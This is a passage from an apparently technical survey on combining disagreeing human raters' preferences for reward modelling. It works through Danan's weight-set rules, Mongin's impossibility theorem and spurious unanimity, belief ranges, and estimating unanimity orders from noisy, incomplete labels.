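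Averaging the three opinions avoids the cycle and ranks Y above X, with 1.67 points against 1.33. Suppose the rater then considers a fourth opinion, which matches opinion 1 on X and Y but gives Z 5 points. The averages become 1.75 for X and 1.25 for Y, so X now ranks above Y. The possible utilities for X and Y are the same as before, so this reversal violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Danan shows that any method that picks one utility function from each rater's set and adds them with weights also violates it.

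A developer might give up that condition, as relative utilitarianism does. Danan considers a weaker version that applies only when all raters but one are indifferent about everything. Relative utilitarianism satisfies it when every rater is decisive. Even with this version, the impossibility remains if the rule must also tie any two options that two separate parts of the panel would each tie on their own.

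### Ranking by a set of weights

Danan's main alternative is to drop completeness. If a rule satisfies Pareto preference, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the independence axiom, continuity and non-triviality, there is exactly one closed and convex weight set $\Theta$ such that

$$x \succsim y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \sum_i \theta_i u_i(x) \ge \sum_i \theta_i u_i(y) \ \text{ for every } \theta \in \Theta \text{ and every } u_i \in \mathcal{U}_i.$$

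Each $\theta$ is a list of nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and $\mathcal{U}_i$ is rater $i$'s utility set. The collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$ only when all the acceptable weightings support it. (Danan also describes rules that keep completeness and weaken the independence axiom, and two-stage rules that combine both approaches.)

When raters are decisive, a weight set with a single weighting gives Harsanyi's weighted sum, and the set of all possible weightings gives the unanimity order, because it includes the weightings that put all the weight on one rater. The sets in between give orders that rank more pairs than unanimity does but can still leave some pairs unranked.

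Suppose the developer requires each of the three raters to have a weight of at least 0.3. No rater's weight can then exceed 0.4. Every allowed weighting is a mix of the three extreme ones below, so a response that wins under all three wins under every allowed weighting.

| Weights on raters 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
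| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.1 |

A and B now both rank above C, although rater 2 prefers C to A and rater 1 prefers C to B. Their 2-point losses are too small to outweigh the other raters' gains under any allowed weighting. A and B remain incomparable, because A scores higher when rater 1 has the most weight and B scores higher in the other two rows.

As the minimum weight rises, the order ranks more pairs, starting with those where the raters' conflict is mild. B ranks above C once the minimum reaches 0.2, and A ranks above C once it reaches about 0.22. The conflict over A and B is sharper, so B ranks above A only once the minimum reaches about 0.32, close to the one third at which all weights are equal.

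A minimum weight also protects the order against a single unusual rater. Suppose a fourth rater gives D 6 points and the other responses 3 each. Under unanimity, this rater alone would stop A, B and C from ranking above D. If each of the four raters must have a weight of at least 0.2, the fourth rater's weight can't exceed 0.4, and A, B and C still rank above D.

However, these gains require a common scale, just as averaging does. Doubling rater 1's utilities while keeping the minimum at 0.3 makes A rank above B under every allowed weighting. A set of weights avoids this dependence on units only if it contains every way of dividing the weight among some fixed group of raters. The resulting rule is unanimity within that group. If the ranking must also be complete, the group shrinks to one person, the dictator in Mongin's theorem.

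A developer who treats the raters alike has to choose a weight set that stays the same when raters swap weights. Since the set is convex, it then contains the equal weighting. So if the raters are decisive and share a scale, the resulting order never contradicts the ranking by average utility, though it can leave some pairs unranked. For example, the average ranks B above A, but the weight set with a minimum of 0.3 doesn't rank them.

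Undecided raters create gaps in the ranking that no choice of weights can fully remove. Suppose rater 3 isn't sure whether A deserves 2 points or 7. Even with equal weights, A and B are incomparable, because B has the higher average if A gets 2 and A has the higher average if it gets 7. With a minimum weight of 0.3, A also stops ranking above C, because at weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, a score of 2 puts A 0.2 points behind C.

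The theorem doesn't determine which weight set to use, so the developer still has to make an ethical choice about how far the raters' influence may differ. A minimum weight of 0.3 leads to a different conclusion about A and B than a minimum of 0.32. The developer can publish the choice and test how much the order depends on it.

### Utilitarian aggregation for one panel

The impossibility applies to rules that must treat different panels consistently. For a single fixed panel, the weighted-sum result still holds even if every rater is undecided. In *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) represent each rater's preferences and the collective ranking by sets of utility functions. They prove that Pareto preference holds exactly when every collective utility function is a constant plus a weighted sum of functions, one from each rater's set.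 The proof requires a technical condition on the sets, which always holds if each set consists of finitely many functions and their mixes.

The theorem permits a wide range of collective rankings. The developer can select one utility function per rater and one weighting to get a complete ranking from an undecided panel. The collective ranking can also be less complete than any rater's. The weights can depend on which utility function the developer selects. For instance, the collective set might include one function that gives an undecided rater a weight of 1/4 and another that uses a different one of that rater's utility functions and gives it a weight of 3/4.

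This freedom lets a developer rank options that no rater has ranked. Suppose all three raters are undecided between the same two utility functions, one that values candour and one that values encouragement, so none of them ranks A above B or B above A. The developer could adopt only the candour function and rank A above B without violating Pareto preference, which applies only to pairs the raters have ranked.

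*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* proposes a further axiom, Pareto\*, to rule this out. The collective ranking may place $p$ at least as high as $q$ only if at least one rater does. In the example, the developer has to leave A and B unranked.

Under Pareto preference, every collective utility function must come from some combination of the raters' functions. Under Pareto\*, the collective set must contain a weighted sum of the functions in every such combination. The paper proves that Pareto\* is equivalent to this second condition for panels with at least one pair of outcomes that every utility function in every rater's set ranks strictly the same way. The proof that the condition implies Pareto\* is short. If no rater ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$, each rater has some utility function that gives $q$ a higher value. The collective set contains a weighted sum of those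 functions, which also gives $q$ a higher value, so the collective ranking can't put $p$ at least as high as $q$.

If all the members of a panel share one utility set, the two axioms together guarantee that the panel has the same set, apart from changes of units and zero points. The collective ranking therefore leaves the same pairs unranked as the members' rankings do. Danan's weight-set rule satisfies both axioms because it applies every acceptable weighting to every combination of the raters' utility functions.

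When there are many more responses than raters, the raters' utility functions will typically be linearly independent. A complete ranking, represented by a single collective utility function, can then satisfy Pareto\* only by giving undecided raters no weight. To satisfy the axiom, a developer who trains on one score would therefore have to ignore the people who say they can't choose.

All of these results assume that people agree on the probabilities of outcomes. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), a companion paper, applies Pareto\* to people who are also unsure of those probabilities. It finds that Pareto\* then forces the collective ranking to ignore some people's tastes, even when everyone has the same set of beliefs.

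## Combining raters who disagree about facts as well as values

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. But raters often judge a response by its likely effect on the user, and they may disagree about that effect. If they also disagree about values, a developer who wants a single expected-utility ranking must generally either overrule some of their unanimous preferences or follow one rater alone.

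### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose a user asks how to deal with a brother who keeps borrowing money. Response Y advises a frank talk, which will end in either a reconciliation (outcome $a$) or a break (outcome $b$). Response N advises saying nothing, which leaves the relationship strained but intact (outcome $c$). Rater 1 hopes for a reconciliation and expects one. Rater 2 thinks the user would be better off without the brother and expects a break.

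| | Utility of $a$ | Utility of $b$ | Utility of $c$ | Probability of $a$ after Y | Expected utility of Y | Expected utility of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Both raters prefer Y, although each expects the outcome that the other likes least. If the developer averages their utilities, $a$ and $b$ are worth 0.5 each and $c$ is worth 0.6, so N scores higher than Y whatever the chance of a reconciliation.

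Raters who disagree about both the facts and what matters can still prefer the same option because the two disagreements cancel out. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*.

### Mongin's impossibility theorem

A person who maximizes subjective expected utility assigns their own probabilities to states of the world and their own utilities to outcomes, and uses these to rank acts. An act specifies an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, for each state. Act Y yields $a$ if the brother is receptive and $b$ if he isn't, and act N yields $c$ in both states.

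Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, traces the impossibility to a 1979 paper by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser and to Mongin's papers of 1995 and 1998. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* restates the 1998 version, which has finitely many states. Every rater and the developer maximize subjective expected utility, and the developer ranks one act at least as high as another whenever every rater does. The theorem adds two conditions:

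- The raters' probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are linearly independent, so no rater's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'.
- The raters' utilities $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and a constant function are linearly independent, so no rater's utilities are a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

The developer must then adopt one rater's utilities, up to a change of scale, and one rater's probabilities. Raters 1 and 2 meet both conditions.

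Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, give a short proof. By Harsanyi's theorem, the developer's utility function $u_0$ is a weighted sum of the raters' utilities, with weights $\theta_i$. The developer's expected utility for whole acts is also a weighted sum of the raters' expected utilities. Take two acts that differ only in state $s$, where one yields $x$ and the other $y$. Then

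$$p_0(s)\big[u_0(x) - u_0(y)\big] = \sum_i \theta_i\, p_i(s)\big[u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big].$$

Adding these equations over all states gives $u_0(x) - u_0(y) = \sum_i \theta_i [u_i(x) - u_i(y)]$, which confirms that the weights are the same in both sums. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$\sum_i \theta_i \big[p_0(s) - p_i(s)\big]\big[u_i(x) - u_i(y)\big] = 0.$$

Because the utilities are linearly independent, for each rater there are two lotteries that this rater ranks strictly and all the other raters consider equal. For those lotteries, only that rater's term remains. The rater must therefore have zero weight or share the developer's probability for $s$, and this holds for every state. If no two raters have the same probabilities, at most one rater can have positive weight. This proof needs the raters' probabilities to differ but not to be linearly independent.

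The example shows how a compromise between raters can fail. Suppose the developer gives rater 1 a weight of 0.7 and rater 2 a weight of 0.3, and adopts rater 1's probabilities. Y then scores 0.62 and N 0.6, so the developer respects the raters' agreement about Y. But rater 1 is indifferent between $c$ and a lottery with a 60% chance of $a$ and a 40% chance of $b$, while rater 2 prefers $c$. Consider two acts. The first yields $c$ if the brother is unreceptive and the lottery if he is receptive, and the second does the reverse. Rater 1 is indifferent between the acts, and rater 2 prefers the first by 0.56 to 0.44. The developer prefers the second by 0.588 to 0.552, although neither rater does.

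Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that no solution is left if one rater's strict preference must prevail whenever nobody objects. This requirement rules out even dictatorship, because a dictator's indifference can no longer override the other raters' preferences. He also finds that rules without a dictator may exist when the independence conditions fail. For example, if all the raters have the same utilities, the developer can average their probabilities and still respect every unanimous preference.

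### Does dropping completeness help?

The theorem assumes that the developer ranks every pair of acts. A developer willing to leave some acts unranked against each other could keep a set of belief–utility pairs and rank one act above another only when every belief–utility pair in the set ranks them that way.

| Utilities | Probabilities | Y | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's | Rater 1's | 0.8 | 0.6 |
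| Rater 2's | Rater 2's | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rater 1's | Rater 2's | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Rater 2's | Rater 1's | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A set with only the first two rows ranks Y above N. The resulting order is the unanimity order applied to acts, so it respects every unanimous preference and gives neither rater control. As with lotteries, it fails only completeness. Dropping completeness therefore avoids the impossibility, but the developer has to accept spurious unanimity as a reason to choose Y.

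A set with all four rows leaves Y and N unranked. The resulting order never reverses a unanimous preference, because the set includes each rater's own pair, but it omits some unanimous preferences. A developer who uses this set gives up part of the unanimity condition as well as completeness.

Being undecided about probabilities alone isn't enough. With averaged utilities, N beats Y under every belief, so no set of beliefs can put Y first. Danan and colleagues prove a general version for raters who each have a single probability distribution and whose utilities are linearly independent. If the developer combines one utility function with a set of beliefs, respecting unanimity forces that set to contain only one belief, and the impossibility returns.

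Instead of leaving pairs unranked, the developer could average the raters' expected utilities for whole acts, which gives Y 0.8 and N 0.6. This ranking is complete and respects unanimity, but no single belief and utility function can produce it. In the state where the brother is receptive, $a$ contributes 0.4 to the average, $c$ 0.3 and $b$ 0.1. In the other state, the contributions of $a$ and $b$ are swapped. The developer would then value a reconciliation above a break in one state and below it in the other, only because the raters disagree about which state is likely.

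Ordinary reward modelling has a similar effect. The training data contain each rater's verdict on the whole response, which already depends on that rater's forecast. Both raters label Y as better, so a reward model that fits their labels scores Y higher.

### Mongin's case against honoring such agreement

Mongin argues that a decision-maker who follows other people's preferences should have reasons for ranking one option above another, and that people merely preferring it isn't such a reason. The decision-maker may draw only on people's preferences and their reasons for them. If those reasons conflict, the unanimity principle doesn't determine which to accept. Mongin concludes that the agreement is then no reason to favor the option, not that the decision-maker should choose the opposite.

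One of Mongin's examples is a proposed bridge between a poor country with old traditions and a richer, modernized neighbor. Some of the poor country's people expect the bridge to end a way of life they dislike. The rest expect it to bring a little convenience without changing a way of life they love. Everyone wants the bridge, and an outside organization will pay for it. Mongin argues that the organization shouldn't treat this unanimity as a reason to build it. He doesn't assume that anyone is irrational.

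Cases of spurious unanimity, where raters agree for opposite reasons, are easy to construct. Suppose two raters rank two outcomes in opposite ways, and rater 1 thinks some event more likely than not while rater 2 thinks it less likely than not. One act yields rater 1's favorite outcome if the event happens and rater 2's favorite otherwise. Both raters will prefer this act to the reverse, because each thinks it more likely to yield their own favorite. If events can be divided finely enough, even a slight difference in beliefs guarantees that such an event exists. Spurious unanimity is therefore always possible between such raters, but this doesn't establish how often it occurs in their labels.

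Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor better off. One group welcomes the first effect and regrets the second, while the other group feels the reverse. Both groups can still support the bridge if each cares more about the effect it welcomes. Similarly, two raters might both prefer a long, formal answer, one because he likes the length despite disliking the formality, and the other because he likes the formality despite disliking the length.

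This extension casts doubt on far more of the unanimity order, since people often like the same response for different reasons. There is a good argument for stopping earlier. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, point out that people generally approve of trades based on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but when a trade depends on incompatible beliefs, at least one party may be mistaken. On this view, a developer can accept the two raters' agreement about the long, formal answer and still discount their agreement about Y.

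### Narrower unanimity conditions

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, defend the same distinction with the example of a duel. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and losing at −5. Both want to fight if each is at least 85% sure of winning. No shared belief could make both willing, because it would have to give each man more than a five-in-six chance of winning, and they cannot both win.

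They therefore require the developer to follow unanimity only for acts they call lotteries, where all raters agree on the probability of every event that affects the outcome. If all raters are indifferent between two such acts, the developer must be too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the developer's utilities are a linear combination of the raters' utilities and the developer's probabilities are a linear combination of the raters' probabilities. Ruling out negative coefficients requires further conditions.

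The condition about agreed probabilities also determines what the developer believes about disputed events. The proof begins with an event $E$ to which every rater gives a probability of one half, and two outcomes, one of which the developer prefers. One bet gives the first outcome if $E$ happens and the second if it doesn't, and another bet swaps the outcomes. Every rater is indifferent between the bets, so the developer must be too. Since the developer prefers one of the outcomes, the developer must also give $E$ a probability of one half. The theorem assumes that events can be divided as finely as needed, so the proof can extend this result to all other events.

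The restricted condition doesn't apply to Y and N, since the raters disagree about the chance of a reconciliation. But the developer's ranking is complete, so it still has to order them. With equal weights, it puts N first, which neither rater wanted. Gilboa and colleagues mention a similar example by Howard Raiffa from 1968, in which every expert prefers one option although their average utilities and probabilities favor another. Raiffa thought following the averages was the correct procedure.

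Agreement about probabilities can mislead too. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, put it back and keep the result secret. Suppose one ball in 100 is white and the rest are black, and let $E$ be the event that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who draws a black ball gives $E$ a probability of 99%, because the other ball is probably black as well, while someone who draws a white ball gives it 1%. If both report 1%, both drew white balls and $E$ has certainly happened, yet averaging their probabilities gives 1%.

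Raters who label separately may be in the same position, since each may know something the others don't. Mongin uses the urn example to argue against a tentative rule that honors a shared preference only when people agree on both the probabilities and the utilities behind it. That rule avoids the impossibility, but a developer who follows it and maximizes expected utility must also accept every unanimous judgment about which event is more likely. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the restricted condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler can force the developer to follow preferences that everyone would abandon after pooling their information. A developer who knew the raters' beliefs well enough to apply the condition would already know enough to pool that information for them.

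Other conditions accept some agreements between people with different beliefs. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler accept a shared preference only if some single belief would lead everyone to hold it. A stricter condition, which *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* adapts from work by Billot and Qu, requires that each rater would keep the preference under any other rater's beliefs. Whether the shared preference for Y meets these conditions depends on how much both raters value the strained relationship, $c$.

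| Condition for honoring the preference for Y | $c$ is worth 0.6 | $c$ is worth 0.45 | $c$ is worth 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer Y under their own beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some shared belief would make both prefer Y | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both would prefer Y under either rater's beliefs | No | No | Yes |
| Both agree on the probabilities | No | No | No |

The third condition produces the same ranking as the set containing every combination of belief and utility. It is the safest of the first three, because the preference for Y holds whichever rater is right about the brother. The second is more permissive. When $c$ is worth 0.45, a belief of 50% would make Y better for both raters, but neither holds that belief. If rater 2 is right that the chance of a reconciliation is only 20%, Y is worse than N for rater 1.

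### When beliefs are ranges

So far each rater has had a precise probability for every event. Danan and colleagues also consider people who find a range of probabilities plausible. Such a person prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every plausible belief:

$$f \succsim_i g \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \mathbb{E}_p[u_i(f)] \ge \mathbb{E}_p[u_i(g)] \ \text{ for every } p \in P_i.$$

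$P_i$ is rater $i$'s belief set, and the developer has a belief set $P_0$ and a utility function $u_0$. If the raters' utilities are linearly independent, the developer respects every unanimous preference exactly when $u_0$ is a weighted sum of the raters' utilities and $P_0$ lies within the belief set of every rater with positive weight.

For example, suppose France puts the chance of severe warming under some climate policy between 10% and 50%, and Britain puts it between 40% and 60%. A European decision-maker who gives both governments weight can use only probabilities from 40% to 50%. If France's range were 10% to 30%, the ranges wouldn't overlap, and the decision-maker would have to give one government zero weight.

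In the brother example, rater 1 firmly prefers Y only if every chance of a reconciliation that rater 1 finds plausible is at least 60%, and rater 2 only if every chance that rater 2 finds plausible is at most 40%. If their ranges of plausible chances overlap, they cannot both firmly prefer Y, so the spurious agreement disappears. More generally, any belief that all the raters find plausible supports all their shared preferences, so the developer can adopt it without overruling any of them.

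When the ranges don't overlap, Danan and colleagues limit the unanimity condition to acts whose possible outcomes everyone values the same way, apart from units and zero points. The developer can then give every rater weight. The belief set must lie within the convex hull of the raters' belief sets, which contains all weighted averages of their plausible beliefs. In the climate example, the hull runs from 10% to 60%, and it doesn't change if France's range narrows to 10–30%.

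*Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes an earlier proposal by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong that ranks one policy above another only when every belief in the hull supports the ranking, on the grounds that biases may have distorted people's beliefs. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) also builds society's beliefs only from weighted averages of individual ones, so disagreement is the only source of added uncertainty. But using a range of beliefs doesn't protect the raters' shared choice of Y. With equal weights on their utilities, N beats Y at every probability in the hull, from 20% to 80%.

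Nakamura shows that overlapping ranges may not be enough if people find some beliefs more plausible than others. In Nakamura's model, each belief $p$ has a penalty $c(p)$, which is zero for the most plausible beliefs and larger for less plausible ones. A person prefers $f$ to $g$ when

$$\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + c(p) \ge \mathbb{E}_p[u(g)] \quad \text{for every } p,$$

so an unlikely belief can block a preference only if $f$ does much worse than $g$ under it. The developer can respect unanimity and give every rater weight only if at least one belief has a penalty of zero for all of them. If rater 1's single most plausible estimate is 50% and rater 2's is 51%, one of them must get zero weight, even if each finds the other's estimate almost as plausible.

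The proof uses acts that matter to only one rater, so the developer must share that rater's preferences over them and can't give any belief more power to block those preferences than the rater does. However, preferences of this kind can violate transitivity, so a developer who wants a partial order has to use ordinary belief sets. Nakamura proves that such a set may contain only beliefs that every rater with positive weight finds most plausible.

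Spurious unanimity can even arise when people have the same belief set. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* gives the example of two politicians, Ann and Bob, who compare a reform with the status quo. The status quo is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Both think the first state has a probability between 20% and 80%.

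Neither politician considers the status quo at least as good as the reform under every plausible belief. Their reasons are opposite, since the reform is worth 10 to Ann at 80% and 10 to Bob at 20%. The Pareto\* axiom would therefore forbid society to rank the status quo at least as high as the reform. But their average utility from the reform is −20 in both states, so a society that weights them equally prefers the status quo under any belief.

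To fix this, the paper applies Pareto\* only when people value the possible outcomes in the same way. Then, if one belief is chosen from each person's set, society's set must include some weighted average of the chosen beliefs. For instance, if Ann's range is 60% to 80% and Bob's is 20% to 30%, society's range must include some probability from 30% to 60%. Danan and colleagues' condition limits how wide society's range can be, and the restricted Pareto\* limits how much it can leave out. Together they ensure that if everyone has the same belief set, society has it too.

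### When raters' values are close

The impossibility is less severe if raters have nearly the same values. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* considers a developer who may depart slightly from unanimity. Suppose every rater's utility for each outcome is within 0.05 of rater 1's. The developer can then score acts by their expected utility, using rater 1's utilities and a weighted average of all the raters' probabilities. Each act's score will be within 0.05 of the same weighted average of the raters' own expected utilities. So if every rater prefers one act to another, the preferred act's score can be at most 0.1 lower than the other's.

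This approximation lets every rater influence the probabilities, although rater 1 still determines the utilities. It suits a panel of doctors who want the same result for a patient but disagree about which treatment will achieve it. It doesn't help with the advice about the brother, because the raters' utilities for $a$ and $b$ differ by a full point.

### What a label reveals about belief and value

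Set the utilities of $a$ and $b$ to 1 and 0, and let $p$ be the probability that rater 1 gives to a reconciliation. Y then has an expected utility of $p$, so choosing Y over N shows only that $p$ is greater than the rater's utility for $c$. A rater who gives a reconciliation an 80% chance and values $c$ at 0.6 would choose Y, and so would one who gives it a 30% chance and values $c$ at 0.1. Measuring the strength of the preference wouldn't distinguish them, since Y's expected utility is 0.2 higher than N's in both cases.

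To separate belief from value, the developer can ask raters for comparisons with lotteries whose odds are stated. Suppose each lottery yields $a$ with a stated probability and $b$ otherwise. The table shows the probability of $a$ at which each rater would be indifferent.

| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lottery or $c$ | 60% | 40% | Value of $c$ relative to $a$ and $b$ |
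| The lottery or Y | 80% | 20% | Belief about the effect of Y |

The second row shows that the raters disagree about the facts, even though their labels matched. Mongin credits Frank Ramsey with an early use of this method, which treats acts as bets and infers a person's probabilities from how much they value each bet.

The method assumes that a rater values an outcome equally in every state. Suppose a rater thinks the brother is equally likely to be receptive or not, but cares four times as much about what happens if he is receptive. This rater would make the same choices as rater 1, because multiplying the even odds by those stakes gives a ratio of 0.8 to 0.2. Choices between acts therefore can't distinguish the two raters, however many are collected. Raters may also find it hard to compare advice with an imaginary lottery over family relationships.

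Asking raters for probabilities is simpler, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate if they know how the developer will use the answers. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, study people who want the same outcomes, know one another's beliefs, and report to a planner who averages their answers. In their two-person investment example, people whose true beliefs are 60% and 80% report 20% and 100% in equilibrium, so the average is 60% instead of the 70% that honest answers would give. Paid raters rarely know one another's beliefs and may not care how the model turns out, so their incentive to exaggerate is probably weaker.

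A developer could instead ask raters only about the value of outcomes and estimate the probabilities from other evidence, such as follow-up surveys of users who received similar advice. This resembles the ex post approach in economics, which applies unanimity to outcomes but not to uncertain acts. Mongin objects that this approach doesn't specify where the probabilities should come from, and that raters' own forecasts can still be useful evidence, as the urn example shows. Other critics point out that outcomes are seldom final. A rater may value a reconciliation because of what they expect it to lead to, so disagreements about facts can still affect how raters value outcomes.

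## Estimating a unanimity order from noisy and incomplete ratings

The theorems about utility sets assume each rater's preferences are known, but a developer has only labels. Some labels are wrong, and most raters judge only a few pairs. A unanimity order is more sensitive to these problems than an average is, because a single wrong label can remove a ranking.

### Why binary labels aren't enough

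If every rater prefers response $y$ to response $z$, and each labels the pair correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, then five raters will all choose $y$ only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), and twenty raters only 12%. A developer who ranks $y$ above $z$ only when all the labels agree will therefore usually miss a preference that everyone shares if the panel is large.

Small panels err in the other direction, by agreeing unanimously where there is no shared preference. Three raters who toss coins give the same answer 25% of the time. If half the pairs in a dataset are shared preferences, with each label 90% accurate, and the other half are coin tosses, about a quarter of the pairs on which three raters agree are coin tosses. With ten raters, fewer than 1% are, but label errors then break unanimity on 65% of the shared preferences.

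Adding labels can only remove rankings from a unanimity order, whereas it normally makes an average more accurate. If every label has some chance of being wrong, a large enough panel of raters will leave almost no pairs ranked.

The remaining rankings may not be transitive either. If three raters rank A above B above C, but one mislabels the comparison between A and C, the labels unanimously favor A over B and B over C, but not A over C.

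One remedy is to ask each rater about the pair several times and keep that rater's most frequent answer. Three independent answers raise a rater's accuracy from 90% to 97%, and twenty raters then all agree 57% of the time. With five answers, the agreement rate rises to 84%. Repeating questions multiplies the cost of labelling, and it works less well if raters remember their earlier answers.

### Supermajorities and cycles

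A cheaper remedy is to rank $y$ above $z$ when at least 80% of the labels favor it. This rule recovers a shared preference 92% of the time with five raters and 96% of the time with twenty. But when raters choose at random, it still ranks one item above the other 37.5% of the time with five raters, compared with 1.2% with twenty. An 80% threshold therefore handles random errors well on a large panel, but it also overrules a minority of one in five that consistently disagrees.

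The threshold also costs the order its transitivity, even when every label is correct. Consider five raters with these rankings:

| Raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, A |
| 5 | C, A, B |

Four raters prefer A to B and four prefer B to C, but only three prefer A to C. The threshold ranks A above B and B above C and leaves A and C unranked. No utility set can represent these rankings, because every utility set produces a transitive order.

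The developer could restore transitivity by adding the missing ranking of A over C, which three of the five raters support. In a longer chain, each added comparison can reduce that support by one more rater. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, each by four votes to one, as few as two of the five raters may prefer A to D, and the completed order would rank A above D against the majority.

A threshold can even produce a cycle. Suppose $m$ options form one, with each option ranked above the next and the last above the first. A rater with a consistent ranking can agree with at most $m-1$ of these $m$ comparisons, so the average support for them is at most $(m-1)/m$. The developer can therefore rule out cycles among $m$ options by requiring a share of the raters

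$$q > \frac{m-1}{m}.$$

That is more than 75% for four options and more than 90% for ten. A lower quota can allow cycles. For example, if five raters rank five options in the same cyclic order but each starts at a different point, every comparison in the cycle has 80% support. When there are at least as many options as raters, only complete unanimity rules out cycles. A language model can write any number of responses, so there can always be as many options as raters.

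Using a weight set with a minimum weight for each rater relaxes unanimity while keeping the order transitive. Unlike a supermajority rule, it requires the raters' utilities to be on a common scale.

### A model for each rater, with confidence bounds

A developer can also relax the demand on the labels without relaxing unanimity. Instead of fitting a single utility function to rater $i$'s labels, the developer keeps the set $\hat{\mathcal{U}}_i$ of all the functions that those labels don't rule out at some confidence level. The order is then

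$$x \succsim y \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u(x) \ge u(y) \ \text{ for every rater } i \text{ and every } u \in \hat{\mathcal{U}}_i.$$

All these functions together form a utility set, so the order is transitive and extends to lotteries. If each rater's set contains that rater's true utilities, all the raters agree with every ranking in the order.

This method separates pairs that raters dispute from pairs that need more labels. In the example of feedback on a weak short story, suppose the developer has estimated the gap between each rater's scores for any two responses to within 1.5 points. The estimates show that raters conflict over every pair among A, B and C. They don't yet confirm that D is worse than the rest, because each of A, B and C leads D by only one point for some rater. Once the margin of error falls below one point, the order ranks all three above D. Halving the margin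 of error takes about four times as many labels.

The number of raters affects the two kinds of error differently. The developer ranks a disputed pair wrongly only if the set for a rater who objects misses that rater's true utilities. If each set misses them at most 5% of the time, the chance of this error for a given pair is at most 5%, however many raters there are. Detecting a shared preference is harder, because every rater's estimate has to confirm it. For all twenty raters in a group to confirm it 90% of the time, each must do so about 99.5% of the time.

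Few raters give enough labels for this on their own. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, share information between raters by writing rater $i$'s reward as

$$r_i(y) = \langle \psi(\phi(y)),\, \theta_i \rangle.$$

Here $\phi(y)$ is a long list of features from a pretrained model, $\psi$ turns it into a much shorter list of $k$ features that all raters share, and $\theta_i$ contains rater $i$'s weights. The method fits $\psi$ and all the weights together and builds a confidence set around the result.

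The size of that set depends mainly on two terms. The uncertainty about $\psi$ shrinks with the total number of labels from all raters. The uncertainty about personal weights is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{k + \log(N/\delta)}{n},$$

where $N$ is the number of raters, $n$ the number of labels from each, and $\delta$ the allowed chance of error. Other people's labels therefore can't replace a rater's own, but the number needed from each rater grows only slowly as the panel grows. A new rater can reuse $\psi$ and needs labels only to learn $k$ weights.

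Park and colleagues use the sets to choose a cautious policy for each rater, but a developer could use them to build a unanimity order. The guarantee holds only if the shared features can express every rater's true reward. Otherwise, an error common to all the estimates can reverse a preference that all the raters share. When labels are very scarce, Park and colleagues group similar raters and fit one reward per group. A unanimity order built from these group rewards leaves out objections within a group.

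### What rater identity adds

Modeling each rater separately requires a dataset that records who gave each label. Without that record, very different panels can produce the same data. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what cannot be inferred from anonymous labels. The table shows three panels that each choose $y$ over $z$ 90% of the time.

| Panel | Two different raters disagree | The same rater changes their answer |
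|---|---|---|
| All prefer $y$ and mislabel 10% of the time | 18% | 18% |
| 90% always choose $y$, 10% always choose $z$ | 18% | 0% |
| 80% always choose $y$, 20% can't decide and toss a coin | 18% | 10% |

To see what repeated labels add, count a choice of $y$ as $+1$ and a choice of $z$ as $-1$. Let $m_i$ be rater $i$'s average answer, $\mu$ the average of $m_i$ over all raters, and $\tau$ its variance. If a rater's two answers are independent, their product averages $m_i^2$ for that rater, so over the whole panel

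$$\mathbb{E}[Y^{(1)}Y^{(2)}] = \mu^2 + \tau.$$

Labels from different raters reveal $\mu$, and repeated labels from the same raters then reveal $\tau$, the lasting disagreement. The gap between the two columns of the table is always $\tau/2$. Repeated labels still can't identify the undecided raters in the third panel, because a mixture of errors and firm disagreement can produce the same numbers. Identifying them requires giving raters the option to decline the choice.

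Estimating $\tau$ for one pair of responses can take a lot of data. In one simulated case, Saravanan and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.02 and try to show that it is below 0.15. Their general bound guarantees the right conclusion 95% of the time with about 9,000 repeated labels and 36,000 single ones. Far fewer may be enough in practice, and their simulations used 512 single labels and at most 64 repeats.

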